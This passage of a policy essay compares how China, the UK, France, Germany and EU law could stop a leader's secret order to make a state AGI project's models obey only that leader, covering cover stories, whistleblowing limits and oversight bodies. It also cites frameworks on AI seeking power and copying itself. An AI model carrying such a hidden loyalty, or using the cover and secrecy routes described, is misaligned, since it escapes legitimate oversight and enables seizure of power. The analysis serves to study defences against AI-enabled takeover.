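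A more durable constraint is that Xi relies on millions of people to carry out his orders. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials, who "often feign compliance" or do nothing. In January Xi complained of "two-faced" officials who praise the Party's directives and then disregard them. Punishment does not seem to solve the problem. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials who fear punishment for both mistakes and inaction concentrate on looking busy, by documenting everything and reporting the numbers their superiors want.

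Public resistance has helped change policy at least once. In late November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against COVID lockdowns, which Xi had defended for nearly three years. Within two weeks, the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests may not have been decisive, since the virus was already spreading too fast to contain and local governments were running out of money for tests. In either case, the policy had stopped working because it depended on too many people, and Xi gave it up.

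These are real limits on what a Chinese leader can achieve. A county official can frustrate a campaign against pollution by stalling, but he will never receive the test order, and a model that follows that order will carry it out without delay.

There is also good evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo to mobilise resources, but also to put applications first. The government's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through factories, hospitals, schools and public services. Cowhig describes it as an umbrella strategy with no single budget or project. Like the survey by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, this evidence makes a state-run AGI project in China seem less likely, at least for now, but it does not affect who could restrain the leader of such a project if one existed.

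Chinese regulators also take seriously the possibility that people could lose control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an official safety framework warned in September 2024 that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power, and a later version added that their intelligence might make a sudden leap. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines saying that users should keep the final say over AI agents' decisions. In July Xi said at a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In September a new version of the framework named loss of control as a core risk, but Martin points out that the framework is guidance, not law.

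This caution could slow a reckless project, and engineers who test models for power-seeking might also notice a hidden loyalty. But an AI that obeyed only Xi would still be under human control. The guidelines on agents address this problem more directly, because a minister whose model secretly deferred to someone else would not have the final say. Xi chairs the Party commission that directs the internet regulator, so the regulator would have to defy its own superior to enforce the guidelines against him.

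### The test order in China

If Xi sent the project's director a classified order to make the models put Xi's office first, the order would hardly need a cover story about foreign sabotage. Officials must already follow what Party documents call "the Central Committee with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core", so the director could tell his engineers, almost truthfully, that he was making the models loyal to the Party centre. In the armed forces the order might not look irregular, because Xi already has the last word there as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

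The other members of the Politburo have the strongest reason to object. Xi can dismiss any of them today, but he needs people like them to run the country. If the models obeyed him alone, he could run it without such people.

| Possible check | Could Xi remove them? | Would they know in time? | Do they have the legal power to stop him? | Who would have to obey? | Could they act fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
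| National People's Congress | Yes, through the Party | No | Yes, on paper | State officials, who follow the Party | No |
| Politburo Standing Committee | Yes, in practice | Perhaps one or two members | Yes, by majority under Party rules | Guards, soldiers and the project's director | Yes, if they dared to meet |
| Central Committee | Yes, a few at a time | No | Yes, it elects the general secretary | The same people | No, the Politburo has to convene it |
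| Ministry of State Security | Yes | Possibly, if it tests the models | No | The project's staff | Yes |
| Senior officers | Yes | Probably not | No | Their own troops | Yes |
| The project's engineers | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | They could cause delay |

A Chinese engineer would have nobody safe to tell, whereas an American engineer who spoke up early could probably get the order stopped. The Party's investigators and the ministry both answer to Xi, no newspaper would print the story, and the penalties for leaking state secrets include death. If the Chinese engineer did reach a member of the Standing Committee, he would have to sound out his colleagues without alerting the bodyguards who protect them all. Those bodyguards answer to the Party's General Office, and so to Xi.

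Chinese insiders have acted in such conditions once. On 6 October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, three senior leaders had the head of the leadership's guards arrest Mao's widow and her closest allies in a single evening. They had told very few people, but they had the guards' support and no longer had to contend with Mao.

A plot like that would not necessarily save the project from capture. If a few generals and security chiefs arrested Xi and took over the laboratory, they would have models trained to obey one office, and the easiest thing would be to change which office the models obey. China has no body that could insist on an independent check that the models no longer obeyed any single office.

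China would almost certainly not stop the test order while Xi is in power and in good health. If anyone did, it would be a handful of senior Party, security and military leaders acting together, most likely in a coup. Their biggest obstacle is that Xi can remove any of them, even if they learn of the order in time. This judgement is uncertain mainly because outsiders see little of the Party's top ranks. In October an empty chair at a ceremony led to rumours about Hu Chunhua, once a possible successor to Xi, until state television showed him at the plenum. Opposition serious enough to restrain Xi could exist without any public sign of it. A new leader who did not yet control the army would be more likely to be stopped, because his colleagues could still hope to defeat him.

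## The United Kingdom: a sovereign Parliament usually led by the government

A British prime minister is much easier to remove than an American president or the leader of China's Communist Party. But a prime minister who keeps the support of a majority in the House of Commons faces fewer legal limits than a president does, and can keep a great deal secret. British governments ran two large nuclear weapons projects for years while most members of Parliament (MPs) knew little or nothing about them.

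### Dicey's doctrine

Albert Venn Dicey, an Oxford law professor, gave parliamentary sovereignty its standard definition in 1885: Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever". It follows that no Parliament can bind a later one. Dicey knew that legislators were less free in practice. He borrowed an example from the writer Leslie Stephen: an Act ordering the death of all blue-eyed babies would be valid, but legislators would have to be mad to pass it and the public idiotic to obey it.

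Because Parliament is sovereign, a simple majority could close an AGI project or ban hidden loyalties in its models, and no president could veto the Act. A simple majority could also put the models under the prime minister's sole command, and no court could strike that Act down. If a statute required two signatures for any change in whom the models obey, a government with a majority could repeal it whenever it wanted.

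Governments usually have a majority in the House of Commons, because the leader of the party that wins one becomes prime minister. Up to 95 ministers can sit there, and they must vote with the government or resign. The government sets most of the timetable, and only ministers can propose spending. MPs can reject a spending request but last did so in 1919.

MPs can still overrule a government that has lost its majority. In September 2019 Boris Johnson wanted to be free to leave the European Union without an agreement. MPs voted on 3 September to take control of the parliamentary timetable, and by 9 September they had passed a law that required him to ask the EU for a delay. Johnson expelled 21 rebels from the parliamentary party, but in October he sent the request, unsigned. The US Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to impose such a law on a president who vetoed it.

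### Removing a prime minister

The Commons can bring down a government by a simple majority in a vote of no confidence. The prime minister must then resign or call an election. James Callaghan lost such a vote by 311 to 310 in March 1979.

Parties remove their own leaders more often. Keir Starmer's rival Andy Burnham won a seat in Parliament on 18 June 2026, and the next day WTOP News reported that Starmer had vowed to fight (*Starmer vows to fight*, 2026). According to Pylas's *How Keir Starmer will be replaced as UK prime minister* (2026), Starmer conceded on 22 June that he had lost the support of Labour's MPs.

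Under Labour's rules a challenger needs the backing of a fifth of the party's MPs, which meant 81 of 401. Burnham had 349, and nobody else stood, according to ABC News' *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026). Four of the previous six prime ministers had also first taken the job through a party contest. A US president has a fixed four-year term, which his party cannot end early without the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

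Removing a prime minister can take longer than it appears from the days just before the resignation. Many Labour MPs had wanted Starmer to go since the local elections in May. Even after resigning, a prime minister usually stays in office, with full legal powers, until the party has chosen a successor.

| Prime minister | Announced resignation | Handover | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | 24 May 2019 | 24 July 2019 | 61 |
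| Boris Johnson | 7 July 2022 | 6 September 2022 | 61 |
| Liz Truss | 20 October 2022 | 25 October 2022 | 5 |
| Keir Starmer | 22 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 28 |

By convention an outgoing prime minister avoids major new decisions, but the test order would already be under way, and four weeks might be enough to finish it. MPs could insist on a quicker handover in an emergency. In May 1940 Neville Chamberlain won a vote on the war, but so many Conservatives failed to support him that Winston Churchill replaced him two days later.

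A prime minister could first try to remove MPs by calling an election. In 2022 Parliament restored the prime minister's power to have the monarch dissolve it for an election, and barred the courts from reviewing how anyone uses that power. There are no MPs during the campaign, which lasts 25 working days, but the prime minister and other ministers stay in office. The King could in theory refuse a request for an election, but he would need to know of a reason to refuse.

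### The royal prerogative and the courts

The royal prerogative is a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch in person, such as sending troops abroad and making treaties. In practice, ministers now hold these powers and can use them without an Act of Parliament. Ministers can also hire staff, sign contracts and buy computers much as a private person could. They could therefore start an AGI project without a new law if a department had the money.

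Since a 1984 case about trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, judges have been willing to review how ministers use the prerogative, though they leave most judgements about national security to the government. Gina Miller later won two Supreme Court cases that set firmer limits on its use.

The first concerned leaving the EU. Theresa May's government planned to give formal notice under the prerogative, which covers treaties. In January 2017 the court ruled, by eight to three, that only Parliament could authorise this, because leaving would change British law and remove rights that people held under it. Parliament passed the necessary Act within two months.

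The second case concerned Johnson's decision in 2019 to suspend Parliament for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the EU. On 24 September, two weeks after the suspension began, all eleven judges ruled it unlawful. They found that it had stopped Parliament from doing its job of making laws and holding ministers to account, and that Johnson had given no reasonable justification. MPs returned the next day.

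The first Miller case gives a UK judge a better argument against the test order than any available to an American judge. Acts of Parliament give most executive powers to "the Secretary of State", meaning any of the senior ministers who run departments, and very few to the prime minister. If a model overrode the home secretary's lawful decision because the prime minister's office wanted something else, the prime minister would in effect be using the prerogative to defeat an Act. The court would probably rule against that unless Parliament had already passed a law allowing it.

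Claimants can also get into court more easily than in the United States, because they need only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Campaign groups often qualify. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the top official in the overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him in writing to go ahead. Auditors later reported the objection, and a campaign group with no stake in the dam sued. The High Court ruled the aid unlawful in November 1994, but this was more than three years after the order, and a delay that long would be far too slow to stop an AI model from going into use.

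Judges can do much less against an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 they can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. The constitutional courts of France and Germany, by contrast, can strike down a statute. In December 2004 Britain's highest court made such a declaration about a law that let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The government kept using the law for about three months, until Parliament replaced it. Ministers usually respond to these declarations, but a leader trying to capture an AGI project could ignore one without breaking the law.

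Political limits on the prerogative can also be strong. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support military action in Syria and lost by 285 to 272, with 30 of his own MPs voting against him. He accepted the result within minutes, although he had no legal duty to do so. By contrast, President Trump carried on with the war in Iran after both chambers of Congress had told him to stop.

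### How Attlee's government made the bomb

During the Second World War Churchill treated the atomic bomb as his own business. In March 1944 John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's part in the work, suggested telling the ministers who ran the army, navy and air force about the bomb. Churchill wrote back "I do not agree", according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. By then some leaders of the US Congress had heard about the Manhattan Project, but only Churchill and Anderson in Britain's War Cabinet knew much about it.

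Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, at first consulted more widely, through a cabinet committee on atomic energy known as GEN 75. In October 1946 the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, told the committee that the country could not afford a uranium plant costing £30 million to £40 million. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, overcame their objections by insisting that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on top.

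On 8 January 1947 Attlee asked a new committee, GEN 163, to decide whether to develop an atomic bomb. The committee met only once. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Attlee and five other ministers approved the project, and Dalton and Cripps were not among them. *What's the Context?* (2022), a history published by the government, says the absence of the spending ministers was "no coincidence".

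Parliament heard about the project sixteen months later, on 12 May 1948. According to Hansard (1948), the official record of debates, the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told MPs that Britain was developing "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons", and refused to say more. The project came under the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces, and its costs went into that ministry's budget.

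When Churchill returned to power in 1951, officials had to explain to him how Attlee's governments had concealed the cost. In October 1952, three weeks after the first British test, he told the Commons he was "rather astonished" that well over £100 million could be spent without Parliament knowing (Hansard, 1952). In the same answer he said his own government would follow Attlee's precedent on publishing the accounts. Five days later a Conservative MP objected that the ministry's published estimates for that year contained exactly £100 million, which any member could have found (Hansard, 1952). If he was right, the sum was public, but ministers would not discuss what it bought. They were still refusing to give figures in 1956 (Hansard, 1956).

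Most of the people Attlee kept the secret from would probably have supported building the bomb, and he was not using the secrecy to seize power. Churchill, as leader of the opposition, had said in November 1945 that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody in the Commons challenged him. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether MPs would resist a prime minister who wanted sole control of an AGI project. It is much stronger evidence that a prime minister can choose which ministers take part in a decision and hide a very expensive project inside an ordinary budget.

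Cabinets have sometimes demanded a greater say. In July 1954 a cabinet meeting on the hydrogen bomb broke up in disarray, partly because ministers complained that Churchill had not consulted them. They discussed the bomb twice more before approving it. But they could complain only because Churchill had brought the matter to them.

### Chevaline

Britain's Polaris submarines began carrying nuclear missiles in 1968, when officials already feared that new Soviet defences around Moscow might stop the missiles. On 30 October 1973 Edward Heath and three other ministers approved an upgrade, later called Chevaline, to get the warheads past those defences. Heath lost power four months later. His Labour successor, Harold Wilson, continued the work, although Labour's manifesto in October 1974 renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Wilson told the full cabinet that November that the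 planned improvements were "relatively cheap".

The estimate for Chevaline that year was about £170 million over ten years. By 1977 it had risen to £810 million, and Callaghan and a small group of ministers decided to carry on. Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary, told Parliament about the project on 24 January 1980, when the cost had reached £1 billion. Inflation accounts for most of the final increase, since in 1972 prices the estimate rose from £494 million in 1977 to £530 million in 1980. A week later Pym refused to say how much the government had spent each year, because that would give away the timetable (Hansard (1980)).

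*Britain and the Chevaline Project*, an academic history, reports that the project had stayed secret even from many cabinet ministers in four governments. The prime minister changed three times between Heath's approval and Pym's statement, and the governing party twice. Each new prime minister inherited a secret programme and had reasons to continue it. The same could happen with an AGI project. If a party removed a prime minister after the test order, the next one would inherit the altered models.

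### Committees and the House of Lords

Governments have become more open about large nuclear decisions. In March 2007 Tony Blair let the Commons vote on renewing Trident, the successor to Polaris, and MPs approved it by 409 to 161. But the Public Accounts Committee, which checks for the Commons whether departments spend money properly, says MPs still see too little of the spending. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that nuclear programmes took £10.9 billion, or 18 percent of the defence budget, in 2024–25.

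On 4 June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee to examine defence nuclear spending. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee had complained in a hearing that his committee first asked for such a body more than two years earlier. Under the plan in *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), the prime minister would appoint the members. A similar committee for an AGI project would be better than none, but its members would be chosen by the prime minister, the person it would most need to watch.

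Ordinary select committees are more independent. MPs elect the chairs, and the government cannot dismiss them. Committees can call witnesses and ask for documents, but ministers decide what civil servants may tell them, and a witness who stays away risks little. Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear before one in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him, but in July 2019 he became Johnson's chief adviser.

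The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material. It has nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. In July 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson wanted Chris Grayling in the chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes. Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party, but Lewis kept the chair.

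Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has less power than its independence suggests. It mostly examines operations after they have finished, and ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. The prime minister sees its reports before Parliament does and can remove passages. The committee sent Boris Johnson, then prime minister, a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after an election. The committee covers the intelligence agencies and some related work in other departments, so an AGI project run by the science department would probably fall outside its remit unless Parliament or the prime minister extended it.

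The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and bills that deal only with money for a month. It can veto a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, so a prime minister who wanted to cancel an election by law would need the consent of both Houses. But the test order needs no bill, so the Lords could do little except ask questions about it.

### What the government runs in AI

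The British government has no known AGI project. Its best-known AI body, the AI Security Institute, tests new models that companies give it voluntarily. Ministers created it within the science and technology department in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government also paid for Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 with about 5,400 advanced chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at the largest American companies. A Sovereign AI Unit, announced the same summer, received up to £500 million to support British AI.

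None of these needed its own Act, because ministers relied on their ordinary powers and on money that Parliament votes every year. Such bodies are therefore easy to start. They are also easy to redirect, because no statute sets out whom the institute's staff must inform if a minister changes its purpose.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, including work on AI, has had its own Act since 2022. It can choose projects without a minister's approval, but ministers can give it directions on national security grounds. Parliament also exempted it from freedom of information requests. The power to give directions and the exemption would both help a prime minister who wanted to use a similar agency for the test order.

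Parliament can give the government control of a private company very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it passed an Act in one day that let the business secretary direct how British Steel ran its plant at Scunthorpe. In the United States, the courts made President Truman give up the steel mills he had seized because no statute authorised the seizure. A British government with a majority could get such a statute within a day. Taking over Google DeepMind would be harder, because many of the chips are abroad and its American parent company could move the model weights.

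### The test order in the United Kingdom

The project's director might not find the order very strange. Since the 1960s no commander of a British missile submarine has been allowed to fire without the prime minister's specific authority, and officials accept this as a safeguard. A prime minister could present the new rule for the models as the same kind of safeguard.

An engineer who saw through the story would have few safe ways to report it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public interest defence for leaking. It also does not protect an official who takes secrets to an ordinary MP, whereas American law protects one who takes them to the intelligence committees of Congress. The safest course would be to tell a senior civil servant. Senior civil servants are permanent staff who serve governments of any party, but a prime minister can still move them out of their posts. Many would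 also first take the matter to the cabinet secretary, who works closely with the prime minister.

The order would be much more likely to fail if it reached a cabinet minister. The prime minister can dismiss ministers, but they remain MPs or peers, and many of them would like to be prime minister. A minister could resign and describe the order in the Commons, where members cannot be prosecuted for what they say. The Speaker can make the government answer an urgent question the same day. In July 2022 Johnson announced his resignation two days after his chancellor and health secretary quit, because dozens of other ministers and aides had followed them.

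MPs have the legal power to stop the order, and there is good evidence that a prime minister and officials would obey them. Johnson obeyed the law requiring him to seek a Brexit delay and the ruling in the second Miller case, although he strongly opposed both. MPs could pass an emergency Act in a day if enough of the governing party supported it. They would have to insist that independent engineers inspect the models before the next prime minister took over. Churchill's acceptance of Attlee's secrecy suggests that a successor might find the arrangement convenient.

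The United Kingdom would probably not stop the test order if it stayed secret. If several cabinet ministers or the Commons learned of it within the first two weeks, they would very likely stop it, with fewer votes and in less time than the US Congress would need. The people most likely to stop it are senior ministers and backbench MPs of the prime minister's own party, supported by the courts. Their biggest difficulty would be learning of the order in time, because British secrecy law gives the few people who know about it little protection if they speak out.

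## France, Germany and the law of the European Union

In most EU states, a court can block or annul a statute that breaks the constitution. The Netherlands is an exception, because Dutch courts may not test Acts of Parliament against the constitution. A French or German government that passed a law to put an AGI project's models under its leader's sole command would probably lose in court, unlike a government in the United Kingdom, where Parliament is sovereign.

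Judges who can annul statutes might never review the test order, because it is not a statute. Their power matters less than how much a leader can do without anyone's approval. A French president decides most defence questions alone, while a German chancellor does not command the army in peacetime.

### The French president and Parliament

French voters elect their president directly for a five-year term. According to Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, an English text of the constitution, the president appoints the prime minister, commands the armed forces and can dissolve the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament. When the government sends troops into action abroad, it must tell Parliament within three days, but Parliament votes only if the operation lasts more than four months.

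The Assembly can bring down the prime minister's government but not the president. It brought down the government in October 1962, after President Charles de Gaulle called a referendum on the direct election of presidents without first putting the change to Parliament. De Gaulle dissolved the Assembly, kept the same prime minister, and won both the referendum and the election that followed.

French governments can also pass laws without a vote on the bill. Under Article 49.3 of the constitution, the prime minister stakes the government's survival on a bill, which passes unless a majority of all 577 deputies votes to bring the government down. Abstentions therefore help the government, and its opponents on the left and the far right have to vote together to defeat it. In March 2023, a no-confidence motion over a pension reform fell nine votes short. The procedure is risky when the opposition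 is large. In December 2024, 331 deputies voted to remove Michel Barnier's government after he used the procedure for a social security budget.

The 2027 budget may pass the same way. RTL's *Budget 2027 : retour à la copie du gouvernement, examen au Sénat* (2026) reported in November that the Assembly had rejected it at first reading. Public Sénat's *Budget 2027 : Sébastien Lecornu prêt à avoir recours au 49.3* (2026) reported that by 2 December Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu was ready to use Article 49.3 and had not ruled out imposing the budget by ordinance as a last resort. The constitution permits an ordinance if Parliament takes longer than 70 days to decide, but no government has ever used one to impose a budget. Unlike members of the US Congress, French deputies may have to bring down the government to cut off an AGI project's funding, and the president who wanted the project would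 still be in office.

Removing a French president requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber (385 deputies and 232 senators), then a two-thirds vote of both sitting together. After the first chamber has voted, the remaining steps can take six weeks, long enough to finish the test order. No court can question the president in the meantime.

Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures a grave crisis requires, if the threat is immediate and has interrupted the normal working of the state. Only de Gaulle has used it. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four retired generals seized Algiers, and kept the powers until the end of September, although the coup collapsed within days. Since 2008, sixty deputies or sixty senators have been able to ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days of emergency powers, whether the emergency still exists. A president would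 gain little by using Article 16 for the test order, because it requires a public address to the nation and the order would work better in secret.

### French judges

The Constitutional Council has nine appointed members, three chosen by the president and three by the head of each chamber, and former presidents may also sit. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a new statute to it before it takes effect, and the Council must rule within a month, or within eight days if the government says the matter is urgent. The Council usually meets these deadlines. For example, opposition deputies referred a law on children's use of social media on 23 July 2026, and the Council ruled 22 days later (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026*, 2026). An opposition of ordinary size can therefore get a quick ruling on a law about an AGI project, but it cannot refer a secret order.

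Challenges to the executive's decisions go to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In October 1962 it annulled de Gaulle's ordinance creating a special military court, shortly before a man the military court had sentenced to death was due to be executed. De Gaulle was furious, but he commuted the sentence. The following January, Parliament, which his supporters now controlled, restored the ordinance's legal force.

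The Conseil d'État has been much more cautious about strategic weapons. President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would resume nuclear tests, and Greenpeace asked the court to annul the decision. The judges ruled in September that the decision was part of the conduct of foreign relations, which they do not review. A president could make the same argument about an AGI project, though it would be weaker if the models were also used to run the tax office.

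### The nuclear force as a precedent

France has already built one strategic programme, its nuclear force, around its president. Ministers of the Fourth Republic began work on a bomb in the 1950s, largely in secret, and de Gaulle inherited the project in 1958. France first tested a bomb in February 1960. Later that year, de Gaulle's government asked Parliament to pay for a nuclear strike force, and many deputies and most senators objected. The prime minister, Michel Debré, used Article 49.3 of the constitution three times to get the bill through the National Assembly without a vote, and all three no-confidence motions against his government failed.

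A government decree in January 1964 gave the president the power to fire France's nuclear weapons, and Parliament never voted on who should hold it. François Mitterrand, then a leading opponent of de Gaulle, attacked the arrangement as rule by one man. In 1983, as president, he said on television that the head of state was the centrepiece of French deterrence.

The French president's control over nuclear weapons now goes well beyond the order to fire. The defence ministry's brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* describes the president as the sole decision-maker on the weapons' use, doctrine and the size of the force. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. In an Assemblée nationale report, the chair of its defence committee called deterrence the president's weapon.

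Parliament's role is to vote on the money. It passes multi-year military programming laws, the latest of which raised planned spending to €449.3 billion up to 2030. Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* points out that this figure is only a ceiling and that each annual budget still has to provide the funds. Deputies can therefore object every year, but the government can use Article 49.3 each time.

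France also has elaborate controls to prevent misuse of the weapons. The prime minister has to guarantee that nobody can tamper with them, use them against the president's instructions or fire them without the president's order. A general inspects these arrangements and, under a 2007 decree from the Ministère des Armées, answers directly to the president. These controls protect the president's command from everyone else, but nobody has the job of protecting the country from the president. If officials copied them for an AGI project, the test order would be very close to the official design.

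French officers and officials have two good reasons to accept this for nuclear weapons, neither of which applies to AGI. A decision to retaliate might have to come within minutes, and a president cannot use the weapons to run the ministries or win an election.

### Germany's divided executive

A German chancellor has less personal authority than a French president or a British prime minister. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, lets the chancellor set general policy but makes each minister responsible for running a department. The defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime. Command normally passes to the chancellor only after the Bundestag, the elected chamber, agrees by a two-thirds vote that the country is under armed attack and the Bundesrat, which represents the sixteen states, consents.

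Almost every German government has been a coalition, so a chancellor who dismisses another party's ministers risks losing the government's majority. When Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, in November 2024, Lindner's party left the coalition and Scholz lost his majority that night. Coalition partners have also acted over abuses of security powers. In October 1962 police occupied the offices of the magazine *Der Spiegel* after it published an article on weaknesses in the army, and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, misled the Bundestag about his part in the arrest of its author. All five ministers from the smaller governing party resigned, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had to form a new cabinet without Strauss.

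The Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad before they begin, a rule the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the Basic Law in 1994. In an emergency the government can act first, but it must bring the troops home if the Bundestag then refuses approval. A chancellor could not have waged a war like President Trump's war on Iran for months against parliament's wishes. The rule would not stop the test order, because installing a model on the army's computers is not a deployment of troops.

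The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, which protects chancellors whose opponents cannot agree on a replacement. This procedure, the constructive vote of no confidence, has succeeded once, on 1 October 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. An attempt against Willy Brandt in 1972 failed by two votes, and it later emerged that East German intelligence had bribed at least one opposition member. Kohl took office on the day of the vote, so a chancellor who lost such a vote, unlike an outgoing British prime minister, would have no time to finish the test order.

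A minority in the Bundestag, unlike one in the US Congress, can investigate without the majority's permission. If a quarter of the members demand a committee of inquiry, the Bundestag must set one up, and the committee can hear secret evidence behind closed doors.

The Länder are a further check because the chancellor does not appoint their officials and cannot dismiss them. They run most of the police, and each has its own domestic intelligence office. Many federal laws need the Bundesrat's consent, and any Land government can ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal statute. However, the Länder have no right to inspect a federal military laboratory, so, like American states, they would be a more effective check once information about a secret project had leaked.

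### The Constitutional Court and the foreign intelligence service

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the Constitutional Court's sixteen judges, by a two-thirds majority, for a single term of twelve years. Because the government needs opposition votes to elect a judge, the court is less likely to be what Tsebelis calls an absorbed veto player.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has a strong record against governments. In November 2023, on a complaint from opposition members of the Bundestag, it annulled the Scholz government's transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic credit to a climate fund. The government obeyed, and the resulting budget gap contributed to the coalition's breakup a year later. The court can also act quickly. In July 2023 a single member of the Bundestag, Thomas Heilmann, complained that he had not had time to study a bill on heating systems, and the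 court stopped the final vote two days before it was due.

The ruling most relevant to a secret AGI project concerned the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which spies abroad. Edward Snowden's leaks had led the Bundestag to investigate the BND, and in 2016 the Bundestag passed a law that gave much of the existing surveillance a legal basis. The law let the BND search foreigners' calls and messages in bulk. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreign, challenged the law before the court.

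The journalists could not prove that the BND had intercepted their messages. In the United States, the same lack of proof had ended the case in *Clapper*. The German judges accepted that people usually cannot know they are under secret surveillance, and that journalists who dealt with the BND's probable targets were sufficiently likely to be affected.

The government mainly argued that the Basic Law did not protect foreigners in other countries against German surveillance. On 19 May 2020 the court rejected this, ruling that the Basic Law's fundamental rights bind German officials wherever they act. The judges allowed bulk surveillance but required the law to define its purposes, protect journalists' sources and lawyers' clients, and create independent supervision. One set of supervisors had to decide cases as a court would and be able to bind the BND, and another had to be able to inspect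 any part of the surveillance on its own initiative. Both needed their own budget and staff, and the BND could not withhold files from them by citing a promise of secrecy to a foreign service.

The court ruled more than two years after the complaint and left the unconstitutional law in force for another nineteen months so that parliament could replace it. Parliament amended the law in 2021, and the new Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. An AGI project needs inspectors of this kind, with a right to look at training runs before anyone complains. The Control Council supervises only the BND, so the Bundestag would have to create a similar body for an AGI project at the start.

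The court applied similar reasoning to automated analysis in February 2023. It struck down a Hamburg law that let police combine large databases to look for suspects, and told Hesse, which already used software from the American company Palantir, to narrow its own law.

### What EU law adds

EU law takes precedence over national statutes, but it applies to only part of an AGI project. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

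The EU's Court of Justice has tried to keep governments from reading that phrase too broadly. In October 2020 it ruled that France could not routinely make phone and internet companies store everyone's connection data, although it could do so for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. The court held that EU law covers duties a state places on companies, but not work its own agencies do without them. An AGI project run through contractors might therefore fall partly under EU law, while one in a state laboratory could fall outside it. But national judges have to apply the ruling, and in April 2021 the Conseil d'État found that France faced a serious enough threat and allowed the government to continue much of the storage.

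The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion also covers private contractors. The word "exclusively" matters for the test order because the same models would also serve civilian ministries. A model that helps to decide who receives welfare payments falls under the Act, and a hidden loyalty to the president's office would be hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on human oversight and record-keeping. But regulators would have the right to examine only the civilian version and its documents, so a government could train the loyalty into a separate military version.

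The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires governments to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

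The treaty's exemptions remove most of its value here. It does not cover national defence. A government also need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although the government must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The test order would violate that last condition, but the treaty has no court to enforce it. The defence exemption is in one way broader than the AI Act's, because it does not require the system to serve defence exclusively. The EU's ratification also cannot give the EU control over national security, which the member states never transferred to it.

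### Hungary

Constitutional limits protect a country only while the leader lacks the votes to change them. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in Hungary and just over two thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. A rule required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete it. When the Constitutional Court annulled a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws.

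Hungary's new constitution took effect in 2012. Over the next decade the governing party, Fidesz, filled the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator with loyalists, many on terms of nine or twelve years, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). EU law did little to prevent this. In 2011 the government removed hundreds of judges by lowering their retirement age to 62. The Court of Justice found the change unlawful in 2012 and the government reversed it in 2013, but by then new judges held many of the posts.

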